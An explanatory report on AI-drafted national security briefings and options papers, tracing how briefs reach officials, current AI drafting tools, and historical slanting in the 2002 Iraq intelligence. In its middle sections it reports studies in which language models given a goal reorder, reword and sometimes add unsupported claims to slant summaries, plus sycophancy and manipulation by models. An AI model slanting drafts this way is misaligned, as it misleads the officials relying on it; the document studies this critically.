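# AI-drafted national security briefings tuned for persuasion, and their effect on senior officials' judgment

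## How briefings reach senior officials, and what AI now drafts

A briefing is a short written or spoken summary of intelligence or events that staff prepare for an official who will not read the underlying material. An options paper sets out the courses of action open to a decision maker, with arguments for and against each. Presidents, ministers and their security advisers base their decisions largely on these short documents. Until a few years ago people wrote every draft, but AI systems now write some. Developers and users can tune these systems to persuade readers, so a draft may convince an official without making them better informed.

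A slanted draft's effect depends on how much of the reader's information comes from it and on who handles it before it reaches the reader. The public record is detailed enough to trace most of that route for one briefing.

### The President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief, or PDB, is a daily summary of intelligence for the US president and a small circle of advisers. *What is the PDB?*, the US intelligence agencies' public description, traces it to 1946. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, coordinates the PDB, and CIA analysts write most of the text. In May 2025, Beth Sanner, who once ran the PDB, told the security news site The Cipher Brief that although it goes to a couple of dozen senior officials, it is the president's ("his book") and its writers prepare it with him in mind.

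*First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA's in-house research centre, reconstructs how an issue of the PDB was produced in about 1995. Early in the morning the PDB staff met the briefers, the officers who had just delivered that day's issue, and asked what its readers had wanted to know. The staff chose the next day's topics by weighing those reactions against new secret reporting and the morning newspapers. They asked offices for contributions until late afternoon, while analysts were already drafting. At 8 p.m. the draft went to the CIA's head of analysis and its director, if necessary by secure fax to their homes. Editing continued all night. The book was ready by 5:30 a.m., and the briefers delivered it by hand between 6 and 9. William Webster, who ran the CIA under George H. W. Bush, told an interviewer that he read the night draft before bed and caught up on the editors'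 later changes in the car the next morning.

Very little of what the agencies collect reaches senior officials by this route. The biggest cut comes first. A June 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes software at the National Security Agency, the US eavesdropping service, that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant fraction. The size of that fraction is not public, so outsiders cannot measure the cut.

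Next comes the page limit. A PDB article usually runs to one page, as the former CIA analyst Becky Root explains in *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief*, and its first sentence has to carry the conclusion. Most articles that analysts might write never get a page at all. Thomas Fingar, a former senior intelligence official, told Treverton that the book had too few spaces for even one piece per CIA analyst per year, although the CIA's analytic directorate worked almost entirely for it. (Sanner spoke in passing of a book with six unrelated items. Six a day would make about 2,200 a year.)

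An article selected for the briefing then goes through review. Root suggests that more than five rounds of edits is normal, since the text has to represent the view of the whole intelligence community. In Fingar's time a single piece could take most of a week, and by the time he left, about 70 percent of pieces had input from analysts in more than one agency. The author generally does not write the headline. Shortening the text tends to remove the reasoning. Joshua Bolten, George W. Bush's chief of staff, complained to Treverton about pieces that left out the steps between one small bit of evidence and the conclusion, "maybe for purposes of brevity".

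The best evidence on what a president reads is old. In *TRANSMITTAL OF MEMORANDUM ON PRESIDENT'S READING PACKAGE*, Marshall (1970) reviewed Richard Nixon's morning papers for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Nixon received the PDB and a memorandum that the White House Situation Room prepared for Kissinger's signature. Only about a third of the PDB's items also appeared in the memorandum, which Marshall thought "may be the only piece he ever reads". If so, Nixon never read about two-thirds of the items the CIA had selected, drafted and cleared for him. National Security Council (NSC) staff had written 60 percent of the memorandum's items, Situation Room staff had written 20 percent, and the other 20 percent reproduced agency publications. The writers had little idea what Nixon thought of the packages, because he wrote marginal comments on only about one in six.

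So the text that influenced Nixon most came from a few people near the end of the chain, who mixed intelligence with policy advice and whose work the CIA did not review. Text drafted with AI in an office like that would get fewer checks than text an analyst drafted with AI, and would go through fewer steps before reaching the reader.

Some presidents take in their briefings by listening. Sanner briefed Donald Trump two or three times a week in his first term, for half an hour to an hour, and combined items from several agencies into one account because "he didn't read". Trump attended 12 PDB sessions in roughly the first hundred days of his second term, according to a Politico count cited by The Cipher Brief. The White House responded that his top aides, who receive the PDB themselves, keep him informed. The written draft influences a president like this indirectly, by shaping what the briefer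 or aide says.

### An options paper

Nobody seems to have written a study like Treverton's for options papers, but files from the Nixon years show the main stages. Kissinger designed the NSC's procedures so that a paper would give the president all the realistic alternatives, the pros and cons of each, and the views of every interested agency. The process began with a question from the White House. The agencies drafted answers, Kissinger's staff combined them, and the reader received a summary or cover memorandum with the paper attached.

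A 1970 paper on US forces in Korea presented its options as numbered force "postures", and its review shows one stage of the briefing process. Lynn (1970), in *Memorandum From Laurence E. Lynn, Jr., of the National Security Council Staff*, warned Kissinger that the agencies still disagreed about the postures that cut both American and South Korean forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, held that Posture 3 could neither "stem" a North Korean attack nor "delay" a combined North Korean and Chinese one. Much of the military case for an option can depend on a verb like that. If the summary had kept the verb but left out the Joint Chiefs' objection, Kissinger would have faced a different choice.

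The survey of the Vietnam war that Nixon ordered the day after his inauguration included conflicting views. According to the press report *SECRET VIET STUDY FOR NIXON STIRS FUROR*, one camp expected that a campaign including vigorous attacks on the routes through Laos and Cambodia would deprive North Vietnam of war supplies. The CIA and the Defense Secretary's office were "in total disagreement" and believed that overland routes from China alone would be enough to supply North Vietnam, even under unlimited bombing.

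There is no public count of how many courses of action staff drop before an options paper reaches senior officials. Leaving out alternatives differs from leaving evidence out of a briefing, because a reader who wants more evidence can ask the briefer, but it is hard to ask about an option one has never heard of.

### How a language model writes a draft

A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in billions of passages, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to make the correct continuation more probable. To write, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. No step in this process checks whether a sentence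 is true, so models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations.

The prompt consists of the user's instructions to the model and any documents the user attaches. A staff officer might attach forty cables and ask for one page with the conclusion first. The model will write quite different pages from the same cables depending on whether the officer asks it to "summarise what we know" or "make the case for acting this week".

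Post-training follows a model's initial training and shapes how it answers. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much raters would like them. The drafting model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also leave the drafting model unchanged and use the reward model to select from several drafts. Both approaches favor drafts that raters are predicted to like, and raters can like a draft for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

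### What AI drafts today

*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl traffickers in which a contractor's system wrote evidence summaries for possible criminal cases. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer at the time, recommended treating generative AI models as a "crazy, drunk friend". He would not say whether the agency was using them for anything major on classified networks.

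In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, saying that AI produced the report with no human involvement. Ellis's words, as Defense One reports them, could also describe a machine draft that an analyst then checked. The report's subject and readers are not public.

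The largest documented deployment is in defence. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the portal had 1.5 million users, compared with 80,000 AI users in the department the previous December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

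Michael described those 1.5 million people as daily AI users, which looks wrong. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes another senior official as saying in September that 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly daily. Later that week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Harper's total for all users to date, so the two officials must have been counting different things. The half million is probably the best guide to regular use, but it doesn't separate people who write job descriptions from people who write reports.

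Reports to Congress are the clearest case of AI-drafted papers that go to powerful readers. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites government audit figures showing that Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said that a user could load all the papers into GenAI.mil and get in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He was speaking as an imagined, delighted employee, so the numbers are illustrative, not measured. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had a short-staffed team generate one such report with AI, and a week later the team told him it was the best they had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. The praise also came from the team that sent the report to Congress, which sets their budget.

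In Britain, AI also helps with reading briefings. Officials put decisions to ministers in "submissions", the closest British equivalent of the options paper. By early 2025, a government tool called Redbox could summarise their recommendations, and it had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and the science department, according to the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*. The think tank expected ministers to question such tools directly as well as commissioning work from officials. It also warned that a model's first draft of a submission may implicitly rank some political principles above others, and that an official who doesn't notice will pass that ranking on to the minister as advice. Singapore's civil servants have a similar assistant, Pair Chat, for emails, research and ideas. Both tools are for the civil service in general, and the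 published figures do not cover foreign ministries or intelligence services.

Much of what officials have announced is still a plan. Ellis promised AI "coworkers" on the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. He said they would leave the thinking to the analysts, but would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from the thinking, because they are the conclusions at the top of an assessment, the part a busy reader is most likely to see. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's own journal, classes generative AI as the first "cognitive technology" the agencies have adopted. Harper reports that the Pentagon intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. According to Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace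 AI*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and the National Security Agency planned a new centre for AI.

It is not publicly known whether a head of government has read an AI-drafted briefing. The Cipher Brief's June 2026 article comes closest to confirming it, reporting that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement", but that sentence is in a passage about satellite and aerial imagery and names neither a product nor a reader. Linda Weissgold, a former head of CIA analysis, told Bajak in 2024 that she doubted any president would accept "the black box just told me so" from the intelligence community. But her objection concerns conclusions that nobody can explain, and an analyst who signs off a model's page can usually give an explanation. It will take a long time to find out from the archives,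 because most PDBs stay classified for decades, and the large releases so far stop with the Ford administration, which left office in 1977.

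## What "tuned for impact" and "distorted judgment" mean

A draft is tuned for impact when training, instructions or feedback have shaped it to change or win over its reader, whether or not this makes the text more accurate. An official's judgment is distorted when a belief, a level of confidence or a decision differs from what the same official would reach from a full and neutral account of the same evidence. Either can occur without the other. An official may notice the persuasion in a tuned draft and discount it, and an honest draft can mislead if it contains a mistake.

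*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separately measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The frequency of the cues did not reliably predict the size of the change. The participants were crowd workers, not officials, but the result is a reason not to infer distorted judgment from a briefing's wording alone.

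The US intelligence agencies' analytic standards already prohibit something close to tuning. Assessments must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for" the advocacy of an audience, agenda or policy. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021), the agencies' former ombudsman for such complaints, counts it as politicization when managers direct analysts toward a predetermined conclusion, even if they fail, and when analysts bend their own work for or against a policy. Both cases involve a person who prefers a particular conclusion or policy, but a language model can slant a briefing without anyone having such a preference, for instance because the raters who trained it liked confident prose.

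Distortion as defined here therefore doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, made the same choice about how to judge misleading claims by politicians. It dropped the speaker's intention from its test because intention is hard to establish and arguing about it causes needless controversy (*Misleadingness*, 2021).

### Hallucination, sycophancy, advocacy and honest persuasion

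Hallucinations have no consistent direction. A model that invents a troop movement in one brief may invent a ceasefire in the next. Tuning for impact pushes the errors in one direction, so they add up over a year of briefs instead of partly cancelling out. Some communication falls between hallucinating and lying. *AVCORP* (2026), a classification of deceptive communication, has a class for speech that is careless of truth, which includes speaking "purely to produce an effect". That would fairly describe a model whose training rewarded only the reader's reaction.

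Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. In a government office, the user is often a staff officer and the reader is someone more senior, so a sycophantic model may endorse the officer's hunch and give the senior reader a better-written version of it. If a minister questions the model directly, sycophancy mostly reinforces the minister's existing opinion. Tuning for impact can instead push a reader toward an unwelcome conclusion. Human advisers flatter too, and Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, calls the difference between informing power and flattering it "the oldest problem in the craft" of intelligence.

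Open advocacy is a normal part of an options paper. When a department signs a recommendation, the reader knows it is trying to persuade and can discount for that. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) includes this in an economic model where a sender is penalized separately for making untrue statements and for creating false beliefs. A rational reader corrects for predictable exaggeration and so isn't deceived by it, but a reader who expects exaggeration can be deceived by a literally true message because they discount that too. An accurate warning may therefore distort an official's judgment if months of inflated ones have led them to underreact.

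Honest persuasion can change an official's mind as much as any slanted brief. Akbulut and colleagues call it rational persuasion. It offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it works only if these survive the reader's scrutiny. A large change of mind is therefore not a sign of distortion. Some official definitions do not clearly separate persuasion from manipulation. A European definition of harmful manipulation by AI, which European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes, usefully names "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets, but it lists persuasion among the means alongside deception, even though a good brief on a real emergency ought to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence. The practical way to separate them is to look at how a draft persuades its reader.

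### Four ways a draft can move its reader

Suppose an army is gathering near a border, and an official wants to know whether it will attack. A draft briefing can raise the official's estimate of the chance of an attack in four ways.

- **New evidence.** The army has set up field hospitals, which it did not do before earlier exercises. The official's estimate rises because it should.
- **Selection of true facts.** The draft reports the hospitals and omits that the same brigades trained in the area last spring and went home.
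- **Framing.** The draft includes both facts but opens with the hospitals, and places the brigades "only 40 kilometres from the capital" instead of "in their usual training area". Both descriptions are true.
- **False statement.** The draft adds that the army has cancelled all leave, which no cable reports.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly sorts deception by language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which includes quoting a real source out of context.

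Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested which of these methods models use when given a goal. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with a person facing a decision, three facts in favour of it and three against. Twelve models summarised each set of facts twice. In one version, the model was told only to prepare a decision-support summary. In the other, it was given a role and an employer with an aim, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan. The instructions never told the model to mislead anyone.

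The models kept nearly all the facts, including 99.6 percent of the unfavourable ones under the neutral instruction and 98.5 percent when they had a goal. Having a goal changed the order and wording more. A favourable fact became about 11 percentage points more likely to come before an unfavourable one. All twelve models also shifted their wording toward the goal, on average by the equivalent of about one sentence in five moving from neutral to favourable. Larger models and reasoning modes were not consistently more neutral.

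In the insurance scenario, the model described an annual limit of $8,900 on the family's own costs as "just $8,900", and the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". It also wrote that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the supplied facts supported. The page would have passed a check that all six facts were present.

The researchers then asked whether the slanted summaries were misleading or merely persuasive. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written to promote a goal. In the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they judged the goal-driven summary more likely to produce the desired action 80 percent of the time, and more favourable than the evidence warranted 56 percent of the time. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the figures were 50 and 14 percent. So readers can tell whether a summary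 is misleading or merely persuasive, at least when they have the full list of facts, which senior officials do not.

None of the scenarios concerned national security, and the finding about omissions probably doesn't apply well to briefings. A summary can easily include six short facts, but a model that has to turn forty cables into one page must leave out most of what it reads, so a goal can have a much larger effect on what it includes.

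### A worked example: the strike decision

A drafter can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows what the drafter wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the example's numbers fit a decision about a military strike equally well. A "Bayesian" reader uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

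An official believes there is a 30 percent chance that an attack is coming and will approve a pre-emptive strike if that chance is at least 50 percent. The drafter wants a strike whether or not an attack is coming. Without a brief, the official never approves. If the brief is fully informative, the official approves whenever an attack is coming, which is 30 percent of the time.

The drafter gets more strikes by recommending one whenever the threat is real and also 3 times in 7 when it is not. In 100 such situations, 30 threats are real and 70 are not. The drafter recommends a strike in all 30 real cases and in 30 of the 70 others. After a recommendation, the probability of an attack is

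0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough. The official approves 60 strikes, twice as many as with the fully informative brief, and 30 of them answer a threat that does not exist. If the drafter raised false alarms any more often, the probability would fall below 0.5 and the official would ignore every recommendation.

The 60 percent limit follows from the general rule that a rational reader's beliefs after reading must average out to the belief held before. When the drafter doesn't recommend a strike, the official can be certain that no attack is coming and assigns it a probability of zero. The share of cases in which the drafter recommends a strike, times 0.5, must therefore equal 0.3, which makes that share 60 percent. A more demanding official would force the drafter to be more honest. At a required probability of 0.8, the drafter could win approval only 37.5 percent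 of the time (0.3 / 0.8), and needless strikes would drop from 30 to 7.5 in 100.

This official reads the recommendation correctly, assigning the 0.5 probability that it supports. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach this result by assuming that the reader knows the drafter's rule and that the drafter cannot hide what an investigation finds. Their prosecutor chooses which tests to run but must report the results in full, so the judge has all the evidence there is. Someone who drafts from a stack of cables can leave results out. An AI drafter does follow something like a settled rule, because training fixes much of its behaviour before any crisis starts, but unlike the judge, the official can't see that rule.

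Suppose the official assumes that the drafter raises a false alarm only 1 time in 10. Belief after a recommendation is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81, while the warranted figure is still 0.5. That gap of 0.31 is the distortion. (If the drafter's cables settle the question, a full account would take the official to certainty one way or the other. Half the recommendations are right, so 0.5 is the average of those beliefs.)

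The trusting official also removes the limit on the drafter, who can now recommend a strike every time:

| Drafter's actual false-alarm rate | Rate the official assumes | Strikes per 100 cases | Needless strikes | Official's belief after a recommendation | Warranted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 in 7 | 3 in 7 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 in 7 | 1 in 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
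| Always | 1 in 10 | 100 | 70 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

With enough cases, the official could notice the problem, since a drafter with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 would recommend a strike in only 37 of 100 cases. But few officials face this decision more than once or twice, and after a strike they usually can't learn whether the attack would have come. A rival drafter with the opposite aim might expose the problem sooner.

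Real officials probably fall somewhere between the informed official and the trusting one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a reader who knows that some reports follow an official procedure and others contain whatever a leader wants, but can't tell which kind they have received. An official whose staff use AI for some pages without marking them is in a similar position. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that models behave as the theory predicts. It reports that larger models disclose information in patterns closer to those of Bayesian persuasion, although the readers in its tests were other models.

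### Hard cases

A brief can distort judgment even if every sentence in it is true. Omission alone can't be the test, because any one-page brief omits nearly everything. The Office for Statistics Regulation ran into this problem when defining "misleading". It first compared what people would believe with what the "full" evidence supported, then changed "full" to "relevant" in 2021. Its current test, in *A new definition*, covers an accurate statement that communicates a claim the wider relevant evidence would not support. For example, if interest rates fell from March to April but are still higher than in January, "rates fell from March to April" is correct, but "rates are falling" could mislead. In a briefing, an omission matters if restoring the missing fact would change the official's belief, confidence or decision. The Joint Chiefs' objection to Posture 3 in the 1970 Korea paper would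 easily meet that test.

The watchdog's best-known example also shows that a claim's effect depends on who reads it. In late 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that "debt is falling". This was defensible on one reading, because official forecasts had debt falling as a share of the economy from 2024–25 to 2028–29. But in October 2023 that share was at a record 97.8 percent. The watchdog concluded that an ordinary person would have taken the claim to mean that debt was already falling or that government decisions had lowered it, and neither was true. A finance minister reading the same words in a brief might have asked which measure they referred to. Because the same page can distort one official's judgment but not another's, the definition compares each official only with themselves.

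A vivid warning that comes true is harder to assess. NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set the course of US Cold War strategy, is a well-documented example of tuning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, Robert Lovett advised NSC-68's drafters to write "Hemingway sentences". Secretary of State Dean Acheson later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". It offered President Truman four strategies and dismissed three. Ten weeks after it began to circulate, North Korea invaded South Korea, which made the paper's warning look right.

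But the invasion doesn't prove that the paper's alarm was warranted in April. If an event had a probability of 0.3, a reader whom a vivid page had moved to 0.8 was overconfident even if the event then happened. Historians still dispute whether NSC-68 exaggerated the Soviet threat. NSC-68 also probably didn't distort Truman's decision. He responded by asking for a study of the costs, which delayed the matter. Defence spending for the 1951 fiscal year reached $58 billion, rather than the $13 billion he had proposed, only because of the war, which was new evidence.

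Cardwell (2011), in *NSC 68 and the Problem of Origins*, quotes Acheson as defending vivid writing by saying that if the drafters made their points "clearer than truth", they did no more than most educators do. He is partly right, because a tired official may skim a flat warning and miss it, and a vivid one can then bring the official closer to the view that a careful reading of all the evidence would produce. This justifies making a point as clear as the truth, but making it clearer than that adds confidence the evidence does not support.

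Slanted briefs sometimes lead to good decisions. In the strike example, 30 of the 60 approved strikes answer a real threat. A full account would have led to the same orders, so the slant did not distort those decisions. The other 30 strikes are needless and result from the slant. An official who judges the drafter by one of the good decisions will keep trusting the drafting rule that also led to the needless strikes.

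Suppose instead that an official is too timid, the drafter knows it, and a slanted briefing leads to a good decision that a full account would not have produced. By the definition, the official's judgment is still distorted, because "distorted" describes a gap between two judgments, regardless of which had the better result. The drafter has in effect made the decision, and the official will still have a false picture when making the next one. Akbulut and colleagues similarly hold that manipulation always harms the process by which a person decides, but may or may not harm the outcome.

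### Is there a neutral account to measure against?

The definition of distortion depends on comparison with a full and neutral account, and many people doubt that one can exist. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the middle ground between two positions is itself a position, and that saying nothing favours the stronger side. Giving each side equal space doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a weak view look as credible as a strong one. Intelligence work has a similar problem. Rønn, in *The multifaceted norm of objectivity in intelligence practices*, finds that "objectivity" there covers at least five norms, none of which reduces to another. Two analysts following different norms could both be objective and still write different reports from the same cables.

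These critics are right that nobody can write a perfectly neutral brief, but measuring distortion doesn't require one, and Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that neutrality comes in degrees. One workable method is the paired design that Giannouris and colleagues used, which gives the same model the same facts with and without a goal and compares the drafts. The difference shows the goal's effect, even if neither draft is perfectly neutral. However, this comparison can't detect a slant common to both drafts. That is a real concern, because *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama on controversial issues lean liberal.

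Stray proposes a different standard, under which an answer is neutral if groups with opposing views approve of it highly and about equally. He tested it with 7,434 people who made more than 200,000 ratings. Staff could apply this standard by asking whether officials for and against a strike both accept a page as a fair account of the evidence. This check would catch much of the slant a drafter adds for one side, but a page that passes could still be inaccurate, since both sides can share a mistake.

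The problem is also smaller if the comparison covers only factual claims. The Office for Statistics Regulation now limits its test in this way. People who agree on the figures may still disagree about what the government should do, and the regulator does not judge that. The probability of an attack is also a factual matter, but the official decides how much risk the country should accept. Calling a claim about evidence an opinion does not protect it from challenge. The regulator's *Whose line is it anyway* quotes a High Court judgment that allows people to use statistics "to provoke and to challenge the status quo", but not to mislead.

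Anyone who reports a distortion should still say what it was measured against. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the people who never spoke to the AI also read information cards that favoured one side. The study therefore measures how much a conversation with the model adds to the effect of one-sided cards, and would be a poor guide to the difference in effect between a tuned brief and a fair one.

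Treating the neutral account as a range is also more realistic. Careful analysts who read the cables in the strike example might put the probability of an attack anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. An official who puts it at 0.81 is outside that range, so the belief is distorted compared with any of their accounts. But the official's threshold for a strike, 0.5, is inside the range. Some of the fair accounts would have led to a strike and others would not, so nobody could show that the brief changed the decision.

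## Distortion in briefings written by people

Officials were reading slanted briefings long before AI could write them, so a fair test of an AI draft compares it with what human staff would have written rather than with an ideal briefing. The intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is an unusually well-documented example of slanted briefing by people, because official inquiries in the US and Britain later read the secret papers and questioned the people who had drafted them.

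### The daily briefs on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and had stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found almost nothing to support these conclusions.

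President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the failure. In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission harshly criticized the NIE but called the President's Daily Brief and a more widely circulated companion "even more misleading". The daily briefs drew on much the same intelligence as the NIE, but the CIA presented it in a more alarmist and less nuanced way.

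PDB headlines were part of the problem. The articles are so short that they have little room to express doubt, and the headlines have no room for it. In the report's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, the commissioners noted that headlines were sometimes more alarmist than the text beneath them.

The briefs also returned to the same topics day after day, which gave the impression of many confirming reports when there were very few sources. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Iraq has mobile weapons laboratories, then sees a report that is three times as likely to appear if the laboratories exist as if they don't. By Bayes's rule, the reader's estimate should rise to 56 percent. If four more briefs repeat the report and the reader counts each as a separate confirmation, the estimate climbs to 99 percent, although the evidence still supports only 56.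 In the real case, virtually all the American information on mobile laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

The briefings also often left out qualifications. Some PDB articles attributed a claim to multiple sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one of them. Others used information from a second fabricator, months after an official notice had warned about him. The writers sometimes dismissed contrary evidence as a "cover story" without justifying the label. The agencies also sent senior officials reports that suggested weapons programmes, but not the later information that cast doubt on those reports.

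Senior readers unintentionally made this worse. When one asked a follow-up question, the answer typically went out in the same format as the original brief. One official's questions could therefore lead to a string of briefs that made the topic look more important to everyone else.

The NIE handled doubt better, at least in its body text. It was 90 pages long, almost twice the average, and recorded disagreements. The Energy Department, which had the most expertise in nuclear technology, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were more likely for rockets than for enriching uranium. The State Department's analysts did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies that did accept it had only "moderate confidence".

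But the document's length made readers more likely to stop at the Key Judgments, the summary at the front, which had lost some of their qualifications. The White House had asked in May 2002 for an unclassified paper on the same subject. When staff later tried to make the two texts match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments.

The phrase "most agencies believe" hid the fact that the CIA and the Energy Department rejected each other's reasoning. The CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme without the evidence of the aluminium tubes. The Energy Department rejected that evidence and reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other activities, which the CIA thought insufficient. Months of confident daily briefs may also have led officials to read more certainty into the NIE than its authors intended.

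This evidence reveals more about the briefs than about their effect on readers. The commissioners saw only a limited selection of PDB articles, and their mandate did not cover how policymakers used intelligence, so they never established what Bush or his advisers would have believed after reading a neutral account. According to UPI (2005), Robb said senior officials read the PDB only to find out what would drive the president's schedule that day. If he was right, the brief influenced those officials mainly through the president's reaction to it.

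The commission found no sign that the analysts had set out to mislead anyone, and concluded that they believed what they wrote. But it thought the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their readers, above all the president, interested. So a brief can be tuned for impact even when its writers are sincere and have no policy to promote.

### Britain's September 2002 dossier

On 24 September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes intelligence assessments for ministers. The government wrote the dossier for Parliament and the public, who had less experience of intelligence than ministers, so its effect on them is a poor guide to its effect on senior officials. But the government later released enough of the secret assessments for anyone to compare them with the dossier, and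 the comparison shows how qualifications get lost.

| What the JIC wrote in secret | What the government published |
|---|---|
| "Intelligence remains limited", and much of the assessment rests on judgement | Intelligence "provides a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
| Chemical and biological munitions "could be" ready for firing within 20–45 minutes | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them" |
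| There is "very little intelligence" on a nuclear weapons programme, though Iraq is probably pursuing one | Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |
| One report suggests that Iraq has "lost" the ability to make effective chemical and biological warheads | Nothing |

Officials wanted the public paper on Iraq's weapons to have more impact even before it had a publication date. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016) reproduces an August email in which the Ministry of Defence offered new text about missile facilities, "further to your request to make the public paper more exciting". In the same exchange, the ministry cautioned that a big assembly building "does not automatically make large missiles".

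Much of the dossier's language came from a JIC assessment of 9 September on how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons if attacked. Its authors had reason to assume the worst because military planners needed to prepare for it. The dossier's drafters shortened the assessment's judgements, combined some of them and left out warnings about the evidence. In the assessment, those warnings were in the body rather than the key judgements. An experienced official would have known to check the body for them, but the public had only the dossier.

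Lord Butler's 2004 review concluded that it was "a serious weakness" that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons did not make the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. Butler also thought that publishing the dossier in the committee's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

In his foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, went further than the dossier. He wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was continuing to produce chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, did not question Blair's belief but concluded that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. The JIC had judged only that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, the substances such weapons contain.

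Chilcot's inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. According to an essay for the British Academy, Lord Hutton, who led an earlier judicial inquiry, thought that wording suggestions from Blair's press staff may have "subconsciously influenced" John Scarlett, the JIC chairman responsible for the dossier. A drafter influenced this way would honestly deny having slanted anything, so interviews are a weak test for subconscious influence.

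British officials then judged later evidence against the overstated version. When Iraq published a detailed rebuttal, they dismissed it and prepared press lines under the heading "Iraq: Still Playing Games". The dossier's judgements stood unchallenged until the invasion. Chilcot's inquiry agreed with Butler that the underlying mistake was to combine an intelligence assessment with an argument for a policy. The government had already promised to keep the two apart, one of several reforms that followed Iraq.

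### Pressure from above

A brief can be slanted without anyone ordering it, so the inquiries also examined whether leaders had pressed analysts for particular conclusions. The US commission found no evidence that they had. All the analysts it interviewed said political pressure had never made them change a judgment, and an earlier internal CIA inquiry had found the same.

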